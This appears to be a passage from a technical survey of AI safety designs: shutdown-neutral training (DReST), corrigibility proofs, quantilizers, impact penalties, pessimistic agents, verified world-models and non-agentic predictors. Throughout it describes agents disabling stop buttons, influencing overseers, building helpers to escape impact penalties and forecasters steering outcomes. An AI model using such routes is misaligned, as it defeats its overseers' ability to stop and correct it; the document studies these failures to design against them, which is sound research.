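The rule doesn't use the probabilities of the different lengths. Suppose the operator will stop the robot at noon or in the evening, with equal probability. If the robot leaves the button alone, it will deliver 3 parcels by noon or 8 by evening. If it spends part of the morning tampering, it will deliver 2 or 7, but the probability of being stopped at noon falls to 1%. An expected utility maximiser compares 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 with 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 7 = 6.95, and tampers. Under Neutrality+, the robot compares 3 + 8 = 11 with 2 + 7 = 9, and leaves the button alone.

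Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, compare this to a person who is certain that nothing she does will affect when she dies. She plans for both a short life and a long one, but won't spend money on trying to live longer. The protection works only if disabling the button lowers the robot's total. Otherwise both totals would be 11, and the rule would not favor either option.

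### Training and testing

The training method is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried it on simple agents that collected coins in a small grid. Cullen and colleagues extended it to neural networks and a language model. Each grid contains coins of different values and a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and on the i-th attempt gets this reward for a coin of value c:

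r(c) = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, a is the number of times it has chosen this length before in the series, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, and a coin worth 4 only if it presses the delay button. Dividing by m makes each coin worth 1 for its own length, so the bigger coin gives the agent no reason to delay shutdown. Now suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short trajectory ten times in a row. On the eleventh attempt, choosing the short trajectory again earns 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, while choosing the long one earns 0.9⁻⁵ ≈ 1.69. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't see or remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose between the lengths with equal probability and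 then take the best coin available.

Cullen and colleagues scored agents on two measures. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, Σ p × log₂(1/p). With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.

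Cullen and colleagues trained networks on 976 grids, each at most five squares wide, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. Networks rewarded only with the value of each coin scored 0 for neutrality, and 0.67 or 0.64 for usefulness depending on the learning algorithm. Networks trained with DReST scored about 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality, depending on the algorithm, and 0.74 for usefulness with either one. They were surprised that the DReST networks were more useful, and suspect that choosing at random kept these networks from memorising the training grids.

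The language model, Llama-3.2-3B, read descriptions of the grids and chose among five courses of action. It was trained on 400 such prompts and tested on 1,000 more with larger coin values. A model trained in the ordinary way pressed the delay button and took the bigger coin every time. The DReST model did this 436 times and took the smaller coin without pressing the button the other 564 times, never choosing any of the three inferior options.

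These tests measure POST when the agent knows the result of each choice. Accepting shutdown in the real world depends on Neutrality+, and the evidence for that is much weaker. In 100 further prompts, the language model could either influence a human overseer and weaken the overseer's control, which gave a higher expected reward, or leave the overseer alone, which gave more reward for any given run length. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. An agent that followed Neutrality+ would never have influenced the overseer. The 47% is also close to the rate from choosing at random between two options, so the DReST model may have learned to choose at random whenever a question mentions how long it will run.

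A June 2026 summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests in which four language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. DReST reduced the share of answers in which the models paid by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary training. When there was little to gain from paying, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. The trained models include Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are small by current standards, and none of the tests gave a model a real opportunity to stop anyone from shutting it down.

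Thorstad's main complaint is that DReST agents can give up large gains. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button, and the agent can collect more coins in the longer game. A DReST agent chooses the short game half the time, and would still do so if the long game offered a million coins. It still gets the top score for usefulness, because the measure compares it only with agents that chose the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and that they have yet to test whether agents that follow Neutrality+ are useful in the ordinary sense.

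How much an agent's indifference to its own survival matters depends on who should decide how long it runs. If the operator wants a robot to work until evening, he can leave it on, and the robot will make good use of the time. But if an agent has to look after itself for months without supervision, this indifference could be a serious problem.

### Claims of provable corrigibility

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) claims a complete formal solution to the off-switch game. His agent has five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, keeping its side effects small, and doing its task. He weights them so that a loss on an earlier score outweighs any possible gain on the later ones. For example, if disobeying an order lowers the first score by 100 and the other four can add at most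 10 in total, the agent can't raise its overall score by disobeying to deliver a parcel.

Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where the agent sees only part of the situation. For agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves, he proves an upper limit on the probability that they break the rules, allowing for small errors in what they have learned and how they plan. Thornley's First Theorem does not rule out this agent, because the agent cares about whether it tampers, apart from the consequences.

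The proof assumes that someone has supplied separate scores that really measure deference, honesty and the rest, and that the trained system chooses its actions by these scores. The agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level had learned to pursue something other than its reward, and a system trained on Nayebi's scores might do the same. Errors that are small only on average are also a problem, because a system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find the rare cases where a learned score is wrong, much as the basketball coach found tall players who couldn't play. Nayebi's theorem is a good argument for keeping obedience separate from the task instead of mixing everything into one reward. But it doesn't provide the scores, and most of Thornley's doubts about training a dislike of tampering also apply to learning them.

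Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Checking this is feasible only over a limited period.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also turns to strict priorities. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. The paper adds a shutdown instruction to a game like the off-switch game, lets the robot block or cause its own shutdown, and requires that blocking is never the best choice when the person has given the instruction. But Soares and colleagues noticed in 2015 that an agent with a strict priority to preserve its shutdown mechanism could spend all its time rechecking the button.

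### Corrigibility as the goal

The designs so far combine a task with a willingness to be stopped, and some researchers think the two will always conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper with Soares, has argued that corrigibility is unnatural for a capable agent. Competence at almost any task includes noticing obstacles and finding ways round them, and an operator with a stop button is an obstacle. The agent has to keep making an exception for this obstacle as its planning improves, and pass that exception on to every successor it builds, even though the rest of its reasoning favours getting round the operator. The trolley and Thornley's trade-off with patience are both small, exact examples of this conflict.

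Max Harms replied in *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024) that the conflict comes from giving the agent any goal besides corrigibility. He proposes an agent whose only goal is to be corrigible to a particular person or group, which he calls its principal. The agent treats itself as a tool that may be flawed and tries to keep its principal able to find and fix the flaws. It delivers parcels only because its principal asked it to. Such an agent would repair the loose wire behind the button without being told and would write the version of the trolley software that stops, and it would get better at both as it became more capable.

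Harms also hopes that training would not have to get this goal exactly right. An agent that is nearly corrigible should want its principal to notice where it falls short, so each correction would make the next one easier. With most other goals, an agent whose goal is slightly wrong has a reason to hide the error.

An agent with this goal would use its abilities to stay correctable, which answers the objection that a capable agent can't be corrigible. But the proposal doesn't include a way to give an agent the goal. Harms describes corrigibility mostly through examples, and calls his own attempt at a formula "faux" corrigibility. The agent would also be just as obedient to a principal with terrible plans. Whether the agent helps fix its own mistakes depends on what they are. If it misunderstands what counts as manipulation, it may talk its principal out of a correction while believing that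 it is only giving advice.

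## Can an agent's actions be limited with a guarantee?

The shutdown designs all depend on giving an agent the right attitude to being stopped or corrected. A designer who doubts that this is possible might instead limit what the agent does, so that a mistaken goal causes little harm. To judge such a limit, we need to know what it guarantees, what it assumes and what would break it.

### Quantilizers

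The campus robot might score routes by delivery time and leave out something people care about, such as a newly sown cricket pitch. A maximiser takes the highest-scoring route, even if it is fastest because it crosses the pitch. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a milder rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the routes human couriers take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q, with common routes more likely to be picked than rare ones. If q is 1, it imitates the couriers. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only routes a courier might take.

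Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The best fraction has a total probability of q under D. To make its probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each of them by q, and it gives every other action a probability of zero. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, we can multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

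Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the couriers. Suppose the couriers use 1,000 routes equally often, and one route does 1 unit of harm while the rest do none. Their expected harm is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten highest-scoring routes, so its chance of taking the harmful one is at most one in ten. Its expected harm is at most 0.1, which is 0.001 divided by 0.01. A maximiser would take the harmful route every time if that route had the highest score. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chance of picking the rotten one is small even if nobody knows which apple it is or what makes it rotten.

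Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee of this kind. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post about her results, explains why. If a rule makes an action t times as likely as it was, and all the hidden harm lies in that action, the rule multiplies the expected harm by t. Among rules that never multiply an action's probability by more than 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. If the robot instead gets a bonus for resembling the couriers and maximises the total, it still settles on a single route. In the example, that route becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was among the couriers.

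The designer has to choose q. If the couriers' expected hidden harm is k, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. With k = 0.1 and some made-up scores, the guarantees might be:

| q | Average score | Most expected harm | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 10 | −1 |

Here q = 0.1 is the best of the three, but the designer needs an estimate of k, the harm the score omits, to find this out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when an agent could adjust such a threshold itself as it learns.

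Selecting more strongly for a high score usually raises the limit on harm much faster than it raises the score. A common way to improve a language model's answers is to sample N of them and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. Like quantilizing, this limits the harm, because no answer becomes more than N times as likely as before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if the answers' true quality follows a bell curve, no way of choosing among N samples can beat the average by more than √(2 log N) standard deviations. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 therefore raises the limit on harm a hundredfold, but raises the limit on improvement by less than half, from about 3.0 standard deviations to 4.3.

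### What breaks a quantilizer

MIRI's summary warns that quantilizers behave poorly when they make many choices. Suppose an accident requires three separate choices: unlocking a gate, leaving it open and driving through it onto a railway line. With q = 0.1, each choice can become ten times as likely, so the whole sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. If couriers do this on one trip in a million, the robot might do it on one in a thousand.

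The factor stays at 10 if the harm from each choice doesn't depend on the other choices, because the harms then add up. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses a similar assumption to extend quantilizing to long series of choices in environments with finitely many states, and gives a reasonably fast algorithm. Quantilizing once, over complete plans, also keeps the factor at 10, but the robot can then be only ten times as selective over the whole trip, which leaves it less room to improve on the couriers.

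The guarantee also assumes that the score leaves out harms but not large benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if the omitted benefits can be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. For example, if half the couriers' routes do 100 units of unnoticed good and the other half do 100 units of unnoticed harm, the couriers look harmless on average, but the best-scoring routes might all come from the harmful half. If instead there is a limit to how bad any action can be, either imitation or ordinary maximising gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

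Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One score rewarded a car for being far to the right, when the real aim was to reach a finishing line. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was the score in a pinball game, where a player can earn points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximise the score did so but failed at the real task. The quantilizers did better than this agent every time, but somewhat worse than plain imitation at driving and pinball. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation. The theorem covers only the pinball task, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where quantilizing would help. Carey's networks only approximated quantilizers, because they learned from a limited number of recorded games.

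A harder question is where the trusted distribution comes from. If a program predicts a courier very well, it may put almost all the probability on one route, leaving the quantilizer nothing to choose between. If the program predicts her badly, the distribution includes its errors and may contain routes that no courier would take.

A quantilizer might also build a maximiser and let it make the decisions. MIRI replies that this should be very unlikely under the trusted distribution. If couriers would build a maximiser once in a million trips, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would build one at most once in 10,000 trips. The bound covers delegation like any other action, but a single maximiser might do unlimited harm.

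### Penalties for changing too much

A quantilizer needs a record of trusted behaviour, whereas an impact penalty needs only a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The difficulty with the penalty is measuring how much an action changes the world without counting trivial changes.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the change in what the agent could still achieve. Spilling paint on a factory floor makes it harder to achieve many goals, and one of them may be the goal the designers should have specified. So an agent that stays able to pursue many other goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows what it is. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

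R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect from then on if it pursued the i-th of a set of other goals. The designer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the robot could cross a flower bed for a reward of 1 or go round it for 0.9. If it does nothing, it could get 4, 6 and 10 from three other goals, for a total of 20. Crossing the bed would reduce the 6 to 1, because that goal involves the flowers. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 5/20 ≈ 0.17, which leaves 0.83. Going round would reduce the 10 to 9, for a penalty of about 0.03, which leaves 0.87. The robot therefore goes round. With λ = 0.1, it would cross the bed.

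The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off will be unable to achieve anything if it does nothing, so disabling the switch would greatly increase what it could achieve.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, using 30 randomly generated goals. Their main version passed all five tests. It didn't push a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, bump into a person or disable its off switch. It also rescued a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards, and didn't interfere with a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learner failed the first three tests. In a separate experiment with the crate, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from trapping it.

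Small changes to the design produced strange behaviour. One version compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. That agent rescued the vase, collected its reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break, because this cancelled its impact. Another version compared the world with its starting state, and that agent blocked the pallet. The main version avoids both mistakes by comparing action with inaction at every step.

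Another version looked only one step ahead, and it disabled its off switch. It got one unit of reward for every step it stayed on, and future rewards shrank by 0.4% per step, so staying on forever was worth 250. But if it did nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so doing nothing was worth 249. The penalty was therefore based on a difference of 1, even though the real difference between staying on and shutting down was 250. The main version avoided this by planning nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, but a robot on a real campus doesn't have such a model.

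This result is promising but does not yet provide a guarantee. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the penalised values, but they do not prove that an agent with these values does little harm. Choosing λ also requires judgement. When they set it above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the game and so removed the agent's ability to do anything else.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes by adjusting λ as the agent works. For example, λ could rise by 0.99 after each bad outcome and fall by 0.01 after each good one, so that one bad outcome balances 99 good ones. If a λ close to 10 is always enough to prevent bad outcomes, λ never rises above 10, and the agent can cause at most about 110 bad outcomes in 10,000 attempts, or 1.1%.

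This requires somebody to notice each bad outcome, and the agent to survive its mistakes and learn from them, so it suits minor harms such as scratched doors better than serious ones such as fires. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues had raised a similar objection in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to conformal prediction, the family of statistical methods that the 2026 work draws on. They argued that a method that is right 95% of the time is not good enough if a single error could be disastrous.

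### Helpers and houses

Taylor and colleagues also point out that a penalty on change applies even to changes people asked for. A system that builds a house with as little impact as possible might then keep the owner out, since living there would change his life. They consider exempting the consequences of achieving the goal, but this would also exempt the collapse of a badly built house. Turner and colleagues' method helps because it compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the house is finished, doing nothing lets the owner move in, so locking him out counts as an impact.

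Stuart Armstrong has described a loophole that is harder to close, in which the agent acts through another agent. The penalty measures only what the robot itself could achieve. Suppose the robot builds a helper, which takes over the campus warehouse and uses it to deliver parcels faster. This would normally increase what the robot could achieve, because the robot could use the warehouse too. But the robot can program the helper to ignore its later requests and to hinder it just enough that what it could achieve stays the same. The robot might receive a penalty once, for building the helper, and almost none afterwards.

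If the helper counted as part of the robot, the penalty would include what the helper could achieve. Applying this rule would require a way to tell where an agent ends, but the tests for agency all leave that choice to the observer. Extending the penalty to cover other people's prospects as well as the robot's would also help, but the designer would then have to list those people and know what they might want.

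### Agents that assume the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove a much broader guarantee for an agent that weights world-models and learns as AIXI does. To choose an action, the agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total weight exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy that does best in the worst of those models. This is similar to the worst-case rule in infra-Bayesianism, but here β determines how many models the agent considers.

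Suppose the robot has three main models of a tunnel, with weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1. Using the tunnel is worth 0.9 in the first model, 0.8 in the second and 0.1 in the third, where the tunnel floods. Taking the road is worth at least 0.5 in all three and 0.6 in the first two. If β is 0.8, the robot considers only the first two models, and it takes the tunnel because 0.8 is more than 0.6. If β is 0.9, it considers all three and takes the road.

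Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can choose actions for it. The agent is more likely to ask for help when it thinks the mentor could do much better than its own worst case. It always asks when every option has a worst case of zero.

Now take any event E that has never happened, such as the robot starting a fire. The main theorem is

P(the agent never causes E before the mentor does) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

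where μ_E is an imaginary world that matches the real one until E happens and then gives no reward ever again, and w(μ_E) is the weight the agent gives to this world at the start. The proof has four main steps.

1. As long as E hasn't happened, the real world and μ_E predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed.
2. The weight of the real world is unlikely to fall very far, since the real world is what produces the evidence. The probability that it ever falls to a tenth of its starting value, for example, is at most a tenth.
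3. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E is therefore probably always among the models that the agent considers.
4. In μ_E, an action that causes E leads to zero reward. The agent will choose any action with a better worst case, and if there is none, it will ask the mentor.

E can be any event that some program could recognise from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. If w(μ_E) is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the agent has at least a 99% chance of never causing E before the mentor does.

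Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a coin. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

Pessimism may also help with the robot that printed its own barcodes. Suppose the robot is unsure whether its reward comes from scanned barcodes or satisfied customers. Printing barcodes might be worth 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second, while delivering parcels is worth 0.7 under both. A pessimistic robot that considers both theories will deliver the parcels, because its worst case is then 0.7 instead of 0. Cohen and Hutter present this argument informally, and it works only if the robot finds the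 theory about satisfied customers probable enough to consider.

### The price of pessimism

The guarantee assumes that the true world is one of the agent's hypotheses, which an embedded agent can't count on. It also assumes a mentor who never causes the disaster. If the mentor starts a fire once, fires have a precedent and the theorem no longer covers them. No computer can run the agent with a realistic range of hypotheses, and the proof doesn't establish how long the agent takes to become as good as its mentor.

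The agent may also be much less useful than this result suggests. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a robot pessimistic enough to avoid its first fire may also refuse to make the first delivery to a new building. The imaginary world μ_E resembles the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, where AIXI gets no reward once it stops following some foolish policy. Cohen and Hutter use this defect as a safety measure, but it still discourages the agent from experimenting.

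Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would still outdo a human mentor, because it could exploit patterns that people often miss even when their evidence makes those patterns 99% certain. But at β = 0.99, the theorem covers only events for which w(μ_E) is above 0.01. Experience with the mentor can raise the weight of the true world, but the ratio of μ_E's weight to that weight is fixed. If the agent weights worlds by simplicity and E takes 20 extra bits to describe, this ratio is about one in a million. For a 99% guarantee, β must then be at least about 0.99999999. An agent that disregards only one part in a hundred million of its beliefs will find far fewer patterns certain enough to exploit, so the argument for usefulness and the proof of safety seem to apply to different agents.

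### Proofs about a model of the world

All of these methods limit an agent without saying what counts as harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, instead proposes that people state what the system must not do and a computer check a proof that it won't. The framework has three parts. The world-model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world-model is correct.

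A small example is a rule for when a robot should brake. In the world-model, the robot travels at up to 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then slows by at least 1 metre per second every second. Obstacles stand still, and the sensors detect them at 3.5 metres. The specification is that the robot never hits an obstacle. The proposed rule is to brake as soon as the sensors detect something.

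The verifier has to show that the rule works at every permitted speed v. The robot travels 0.5v metres while it reacts and at most v²/2 metres while it brakes. Both distances increase with v, so the total is greatest at top speed, where it is at most 1 + 2 = 3 metres. This is less than 3.5 metres, so the robot stops in time at every permitted speed, including those that a test at a few speeds would miss.

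The rule could also filter the actions of a more complicated system. A neural network might choose the robot's speed and direction, while a simple program allows each action only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. No proof about the network's reasoning is then needed, as long as the network can't bypass the filter.

But on wet leaves, the robot might slow by only 0.5 metres per second every second. It then needs 1 + 4 = 5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle. The proof is still valid, but it only applies to a campus without wet leaves. Critics of guaranteed safe AI consider this its main weakness, and the problem gets worse as tasks become more ambitious. A model of brakes is short, but a model of how people respond to an AI system's advice would have to include much of human life. A proof based on an ordinary circuit diagram would likewise not have applied to Bird and Layzell's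 evolved radio.

A defender can reply that a world-model is at least written down, so people can criticise and improve it. The model can also allow for weaker braking than expected. If it covers any braking rate between 0.5 and 1 metres per second squared, the verifier rejects the original rule, and the designers have to lower the top speed or fit better sensors. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs at most 0.75 + 2.25 = 3 metres to stop, so the rule is safe again, though deliveries take longer. The robot can also compare its measurements with the model as it drives, and stop if they don't match.

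This is a good reply for brakes, power grids and other systems that engineers already model well. It is less convincing for a capable agent that can act in ways nobody has modelled, since a monitor can detect only the kinds of surprise it measures. The specification can also be hard to write. "Don't hit an obstacle" is easy to state as a formula, but "don't harm anyone" requires us to find people and their interests inside the world-model, which is a version of the problem of finding diamonds inside AIXI's programs.

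ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. Its proposed applications included balancing electricity grids, where good mathematical models already exist.

### Predicting without acting

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who became scientific director of Safeguarded AI in 2024, has also proposed avoiding agents where possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with Michael Cohen and colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Bengio has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build such a system.

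A pure predictor's task is to give the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence. The argument for its safety is that each question has one correct answer, which stays the same whether giving it leads to more computing power or to the system being switched off. So a system that only estimates when parcels will arrive lacks the delivery robot's reason to disable its stop button.

Bengio and colleagues want to use a Scientist AI to check the actions of less trustworthy agents. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and the Scientist AI assigns 97% probability to theories under which the risk of harm is 0.1% and 3% to theories under which it is 50%. The overall risk is about 1.6%, so a filter with a limit of 1% blocks the action. This filter is less extreme than Cohen and Hutter's rule, because an unlikely theory counts in proportion to its probability. The weighting also lets a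 dangerous action through if the Scientist AI assigns too little probability to the one theory that predicts the danger.

No one has yet proved that a trained predictor will have no goals, and goals could return in several ways. The simplest is for a user to add them by repeatedly asking the system which of a thousand actions would deliver the most parcels and carrying out the answer. The predictor and this loop would together behave like an agent with a goal, even if the predictor alone had none.

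Training can also give a predictor an incentive to influence the world. Suppose a system publishes the probability p that a shop will run out of bread, and shoppers respond by stocking up, so that the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 0.5, and its average squared error is 0.25. If the system announces 0 instead, few people stock up, the shop runs out only 10% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.1. A system trained to reduce the error of its published forecasts would learn to announce 0 rather than 0.5, because this makes the outcome easier to predict. Its designers can avoid this by training it only on events that its forecasts can't affect, such as past ones, but they must do so every time they update the system.

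People with goals wrote much of the data that such a system learns from, and a system that continues their text may imitate those goals. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a statement to believe or a style to copy. This would help if the system learned the distinction, but training could still produce a mesa-optimiser, which predicts accurately during training because that serves some other aim. To rule this out, researchers would have to be able to recognise any such aim inside the predictor, or prove that the training method can't produce one.

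## How do the three aims depend on one another?

Bengio's predictor is meant to have no agency at all, but to trust it we need a way to tell whether it has a hidden aim, which is a problem about existing agents. Many other designs also depend on answers that can come only from work on the other two aims, as another errand for the campus robot shows.

### A helper that keeps working

Suppose engineers prove that the robot always stops within two seconds of the operator pressing its button. The robot then programs a motorised trolley to carry some of its parcels. When the operator presses the button, the robot stops, but the trolley carries on across the cricket pitch. The theorem is still true, because it covers only the robot.

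The obvious fix is to prove that the robot and its helpers all stop. *Human Control* uses one variable to record whether the AI system "and any subagents" have shut down. For such a proof, the engineers must decide which of the things the robot has set going are helpers. Candidates include the trolley, a timer that opens the depot doors at six, and a student who has agreed to drop off a parcel.

If only agents count as helpers, the answer depends on the test for agency. Suppose the trolley follows a list of 40 turns, each left, right or straight on, that is the shortest route to the library. It would follow the same list even if the paths changed, so by Kenton and colleagues' causal test the trolley alone is not an agent. An observer who compares the lengths of descriptions, as Orseau and colleagues do, might disagree, because writing out the turns takes about 63 bits, whereas "it wants to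 reach the library" might take only 20. If the engineers use the causal test, the robot can satisfy the theorem by building only helpers that fail the test, even though a heavy trolley on a fixed route can injure people as badly as one that adapts its route.

The requirement is too broad if it covers everything the robot has set going. When told to stop, the robot would have to chase after the student and shut the depot doors, which might injure someone.

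Impact penalties face the same difficulty. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong responded to the suggestion that building a subagent, his word for a helper, would trigger the penalty. He replied that this requires defining subagents in general, which he called "a very tricky unsolved problem" and suspects nobody can solve. The penalty must also exceed the robot's total gain from the helper. If the robot incurs a one-time penalty of 20 for building a helper that earns it 1 extra every day, its gains exceed the penalty within three weeks.

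In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong found that a helper undermines some rules but not others. A rule that the robot must stay able to do something, such as return every parcel, still holds. A rule that the robot must never be able to do something, such as open the exam store, fails badly because a helper can open it instead. If the rule is to keep an ability constant, a helper lets the robot increase that ability but not reduce it.

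Turner has proposed a repair that doesn't require a definition of a helper. It would penalize increases in the robot's ability to achieve its own goal, instead of changes in its ability to achieve other goals. The robot then couldn't hide the benefit it gets from a helper, because that benefit is an increase in the ability the penalty measures. The designer would still have to make the penalty large enough.

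Other guarantees avoid the difficulty because they concern the probability of an event, whatever causes it. A quantilizer's limit covers any machine it builds, whether or not the machine is an agent. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers a fire that the trolley starts, as long as the robot's own observations would reveal it. Safe design therefore needs a definition of agency mainly when the guarantee is about what an agent does or could do.

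The trolley also shows why designers need a theory of ideal agents. Soares and colleagues discovered their careless trolley software by working out what a perfect maximiser of their utility function would do, rather than by watching a robot write it. A perfect planner exploits every loophole it can benefit from, so designers can find out what a proof has to cover by imagining one. If the helper is cleverer than the robot, a proof that the robot will only build helpers that stop may run into the Löbian obstacle.

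### Judging an agent against the wrong ideal

To measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, we have to know what pursuing that goal well would look like. The measures in MacDermott et al. and Orseau et al. need this standard, as does the main proof in Kenton et al. An observer who is wrong about which action is best can also reach the wrong conclusion about the system.

Suppose the robot always cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma, and we want to know whether it is trying to get a high payoff. An observer who follows causal decision theory holds the copy's move fixed. Since the copy cooperates, the robot gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. It always makes the worse move, so it scores 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, or −0.69 if we use a minus sign to mark policies that defeat their goal. An observer who follows evidential decision theory compares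 3 for both cooperating with 1 for both defecting, and gives the robot +0.69. The observers saw the same moves and considered the same goal, but they disagree about whether the robot is pursuing that goal or working against it because they disagree about what an ideal agent would do.

A similar problem arises with the gambler who stakes a fifth of her money on each toss. An observer who thinks a good gambler maximises expected money predicts she will stake everything, and might conclude from her smaller bets that she doesn't care much about money, even though she plays perfectly by the standard of expected log wealth.

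Such a test would also give misleading results for some safe designs. For example, an agent that satisfies Thornley's POST condition might choose at random between a short run with a small coin and a long run with a big one. If we assume its goal is to collect as much coin value as possible, it scores 0 on this choice, the same as a coin toss. Yet within either run, it always takes the best coin it can reach. An inspector who tested it only on choices about shutdown would not see that it is a competent agent with a goal.

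Tests that check only for a system's boundary, such as Critch's, don't need a definition of an ideal agent. But they can't identify agents on their own, since a stone also passes them.

### What each safe design gives up

An ideal agent in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense has preferences that satisfy the four axioms and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. People usually add that it knows its goal and keeps it. Most safe designs drop one of these features on purpose.

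| Design | What it gives up | What might restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only between runs of the same length | Completeness | Trades that reward filling the gaps |
| Strict priority for shutdown orders | Continuity | Training on a single score that lets enough parcels outweigh an order |
| Pessimism | Independence | Pressure to consider fewer bad cases |
| Quantilizer | Maximising | Building a maximiser, or choosing many times in a row |
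| Utility indifference | A fixed value for each outcome | Successors built without the correcting term |
| Deferring to an operator | Certainty about the goal | Learning what the operator wants |
| Impact penalty | Caring only about the task | Helpers whose abilities don't count |

Pessimism violates independence because a pessimist can prefer a mixture of two bets to either bet alone. Suppose a pessimistic robot has one model in which the chance of rain is 20% and another in which it is 90%. A bet that pays 10 if it rains is worth 2 in the model where it does worse, and a bet that pays 10 if it stays dry is worth 1. Tossing a fair coin to decide which bet to take is worth 5 in both models, so the robot prefers the coin toss to either bet. But by independence, a robot that prefers the rain bet to the dry bet should also prefer the rain bet to the coin toss.

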